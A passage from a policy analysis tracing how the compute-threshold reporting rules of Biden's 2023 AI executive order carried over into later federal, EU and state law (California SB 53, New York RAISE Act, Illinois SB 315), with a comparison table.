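President Trump revoked the order with Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025. This ended Commerce's instruction to collect the reports, along with the order's interim thresholds. Section 705 and the survey regulation stayed in force, so BIS could have sent AI companies another survey without a new order, but there is no public evidence that it did. The answers it had already collected remained confidential.

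BIS had not finished its rule on quarterly reports. If it had finished it by the end of 2024, the first notices would have been due on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation. BIS does not appear to have formally withdrawn the draft, but the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still did not contain the proposed section in July 2026.

The January 2024 survey is therefore the only publicly known case of compulsory reporting under section 4.2(a). The order instructed Commerce to make companies report, so companies were legally required to report only what Commerce then asked for. BIS planned to ask companies for any changes "since the survey", which suggests that they had not been sending regular updates. A company that planned a large run after answering the survey may not have had to report it until Commerce issued a new rule or survey. This makes it less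 certain that xAI had to report Grok-3, and nobody outside the company and the government knows whether it did.

There is also no public sign that companies kept reporting their training compute or clusters voluntarily, though some continued to cooperate with the government on testing. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Testing gives officials their own evidence about a model, which the order's reports did not, but it doesn't give them advance notice of a training run.

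By July 2026, Trump had not used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies disclose anything. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that Republicans and industry had considered Biden's use of the act an overreach, but that companies still felt considerable pressure to cooperate with the government.

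## Which of the rules survive in later law?

When Trump revoked the order, its main threshold of 10^26 training operations was already in a second federal rule. On 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Most of it dealt with how many advanced chips could go to each country, but it also required a licence to send the weights of closed AI models to most of the world if their training had exceeded that threshold.

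The order only required developers above the threshold to report, but the export rule would have required them to get permission, or qualify for one of its exceptions, before moving their models abroad. BIS had also run the order's reporting, so it most likely took the threshold from the order.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The next American laws to use the figure were state laws.

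### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order left open whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, and SB 53 includes both. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the law applies.

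The law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model intending to use that much compute. It probably does not cover a company that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, since the definition is based on the compute that the company itself has used or intends to use.

Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that with their affiliates had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year. The order had no revenue test. A new company with billions in investment and few sales could train a model far above the threshold and have only the lighter duties. It would have to publish basic facts about the model on release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

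Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, within 15 days.

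Some of this overlaps with the order. The framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased weights, and the risk summaries resemble the order's red-team reports. But although a compute threshold determines who has to report, a developer can comply fully without disclosing how much compute it used. On release, it must publish facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses.

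The developer also does not have to announce a planned training run, which was the order's most distinctive requirement. The quarterly summaries come closest to advance notice because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, but the model already exists by then.

SB 53 relies on the company's own account, as the order did. The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require the company to hire any. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, a hundred times the maximum fine under the Defense Production Act.

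From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Definitions based on compute make it easy for developers to tell in advance, but they are hard for outsiders to verify because outsiders can usually only estimate the compute used.

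### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had complained that the first text imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments bring the act into line with California's law.

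The change also affected the threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. At the rate Heim and Koessler estimated, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a run just above 10^26 would have cost too little to be covered. The amount of computing needed for a model to be covered would also have risen as computing got cheaper. The final text drops the cost test and uses California's revenue test for the heavier duties.

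The legislators also weakened enforcement somewhat. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the maximum for later violations fell from $30 million to $3 million. The final act also omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in two respects. It gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. It also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three people officials can contact. A new office in the Department of Financial Services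 collects the statement and can ask for more information.

The statement that New York's act requires from companies is much like the registration that Zoe Lofgren preferred to licensing in 2023. The requirement applies to developing a model as well as releasing one, so New York could learn, before a particular model came out, that a company was in the business of training frontier models. The act doesn't require the statement to describe any training run, although the office that controls the form might ask for that.

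Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same definitions, the same 72-hour deadline and a similar disclosure statement, which companies must renew every year instead of every two years. The main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The version the Senate passed also requires the state to publish a list of the large developers that have filed.

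### What the Illinois auditors would check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets rules for the audit. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and may see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

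The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency reports, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The state can ask to see the report, but the company may redact that copy too.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audits as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is true of the company's safety procedures. For example, an auditor could find that a developer promised to test whether a model could help with biological weapons but released it without doing so, which Commerce probably would not have known under the order.

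The audit is much less suited to finding a training run that a company has hidden. It covers only large frontier developers, and a company that claims never to have used more than 10^26 operations does not count as one, so it has no auditor. The law does not require auditors to count chips or compare a company's power consumption with the training it admits to. A careful auditor at a large frontier developer might ask for records of chip use to check that every model above the threshold had a transparency report, but there could then be a dispute over whether those records were "reasonably necessary".

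Companies also choose their own auditors and know roughly when the audit will happen, whereas Shavit wanted random inspections. The Illinois scheme is closer to a financial audit, which works fairly well when most companies are honest and the auditor has a reputation to lose. Few firms yet have the expertise to do these audits, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that they have about a year and a half from the law's enactment to develop it.

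### The lower European threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it has comparable abilities or impact. In the American state laws, by contrast, compute determines which models the rules cover.

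The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations knows in advance that it will meet the condition, so the Commission may learn of the run before it finishes. The notification must show that the model meets the condition, so in practice the developer has to disclose something about the model's compute. Of the laws compared here, the European one therefore comes closest to what section 4.2(a) required of developers, though its threshold is one-tenth as high.

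The EU AI Act's duties on model developers have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, request access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much greater than those BIS proposed in 2024, but they apply to models and documents. The act has no chip registry and no duty to report computing clusters.

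### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, does not revive compulsory reports. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A draft had reportedly asked for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Under Section 3(c), these provisions do not authorize compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits.

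The order covers models with advanced cyber capabilities and doesn't use a compute threshold either. It leaves agencies to design a classified benchmark that identifies these models, and the National Security Agency makes the final decision. This avoids one weakness of the 10^26 threshold, since a small model that is good at hacking would be covered. It also means outsiders can't tell which models are covered.

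The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow. It also finds that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. The similarity is greatest in testing, since the government already had voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. However, participation may be less optional than the text implies. The Research Service notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not specify what happens to companies that refuse.

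On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on AI. None of these commitments depends on how many computing operations a company uses, and the accord is not legally enforceable, so it can't have restored a duty to report.

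It suggests that the largest developers no longer consider outside auditors an unreasonable demand, nearly three months after Illinois passed a law requiring them. But agreeing to an auditor in principle commits a company to very little until someone specifies what the auditor may see.

### Attempts to override the state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the three state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump tried to discourage such laws by executive order in December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a Justice Department task force created solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and a rule that makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal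 Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws, using Colorado's AI law as an example.

An executive order can't repeal a state's law, but the White House can pressure legislators. In Utah, a Republican representative, Doug Fiefia, proposed a bill with the 10^26 threshold and California's $500 million revenue test. The White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, but it did not pass the state Senate.

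Congress could override the three state laws directly. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would have suspended them temporarily. On 23 July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws.

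Obernolte, who challenged Raimondo in 2024 over the legal basis for Biden's reporting rules, is now sponsoring a bill that would apply to the same companies. If it passed, the federal government would no longer need the Defense Production Act to regulate them.

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. It is unclear who would decide whether a law is more protective. There is a good case that Illinois's audits would qualify, but a shorter federal deadline for incident reports might override California's 15-day one. The full text was not yet public at the end of November, and the bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections, which makes a law that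 cancels the state rules outright less likely.

Industry's main argument is that companies need one standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned that inconsistent rules could push some services out of certain states. This is a fair worry about AI laws in general, but a weak one about these three, because they share almost all their definitions and a company with $500 million in revenue can manage two different deadlines.

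### What carried over, and from where

| Instrument | Threshold | Who has duties | Clusters | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order, 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biology | Developers and cluster owners | Above 10^20 operations per second | None in section 4.2 |
| Export rule, January 2025 (abandoned) | 10^26 | Exporters of closed models' weights | Limits on chip exports only | Licence decisions by BIS |
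| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | Developers | No | The Commission may evaluate models |
| SB 53, California | 10^26 | Developers, more if revenue exceeds $500 million | No | None required |
| RAISE Act, New York | 10^26 | The same | No | None required |
| SB 315, Illinois | 10^26 | The same | No | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 | None; a classified cyber benchmark | Developers that volunteer | No | Government access before release |
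| White House accord, September 2026 | None among its reported terms | Six companies, voluntarily | Not among its reported terms | External auditor, not enforceable |

None of the three state laws keeps the order's separate threshold for biology. They cover only foundation models trained on broad data, so a specialised protein model falls outside them no matter how much compute it uses.

The states openly borrowed from each other. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislators rewrote their act to match it, including the opening findings. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as "modeled after" both the California and New York laws.

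The link between Biden's order and California's law is less explicit. SB 53's findings cite a state working group and the governor's report on frontier AI, and do not mention the order. But the order and the law both set the training threshold at a "quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and their drafters are unlikely to have arrived at that phrase independently. It probably reached SB 53 through SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that used the same phrase. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 exactly a year before he signed its successor, SB 53. There is no comparable evidence that the European threshold came from the order. The number and the wording differ, and researchers had been recommending compute thresholds to governments on both sides of the Atlantic.

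SB 1047 also nearly created a successor to the order's duty on clusters. Its final text defined a computing cluster using the order's figures, a network of over 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Anyone operating such a cluster would have had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and ask what they wanted it for. Unlike the federal cloud proposal, the requirement would have applied to American customers as well as foreign ones. It was much closer to what Egan and Heim wanted than anything in the order.

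SB 53 left all of this out. Its only provision on computing clusters is a plan for a public one, CalCompute, which is unrelated to monitoring. Wiener may have dropped the customer checks because cloud companies disliked them, or because the governor's report emphasized transparency by developers.

SB 1047 and early drafts of the RAISE Act would also have required annual audits, so Illinois adopted an idea that had already failed in two states. There is no sign that its legislators considered hardware checks and settled for auditors instead. The audits fill part of the gap that the order left, since someone other than the company now examines its claims. Of those claims, an auditor is still least likely to test the company's count of its own training compute, on which the whole law depends.
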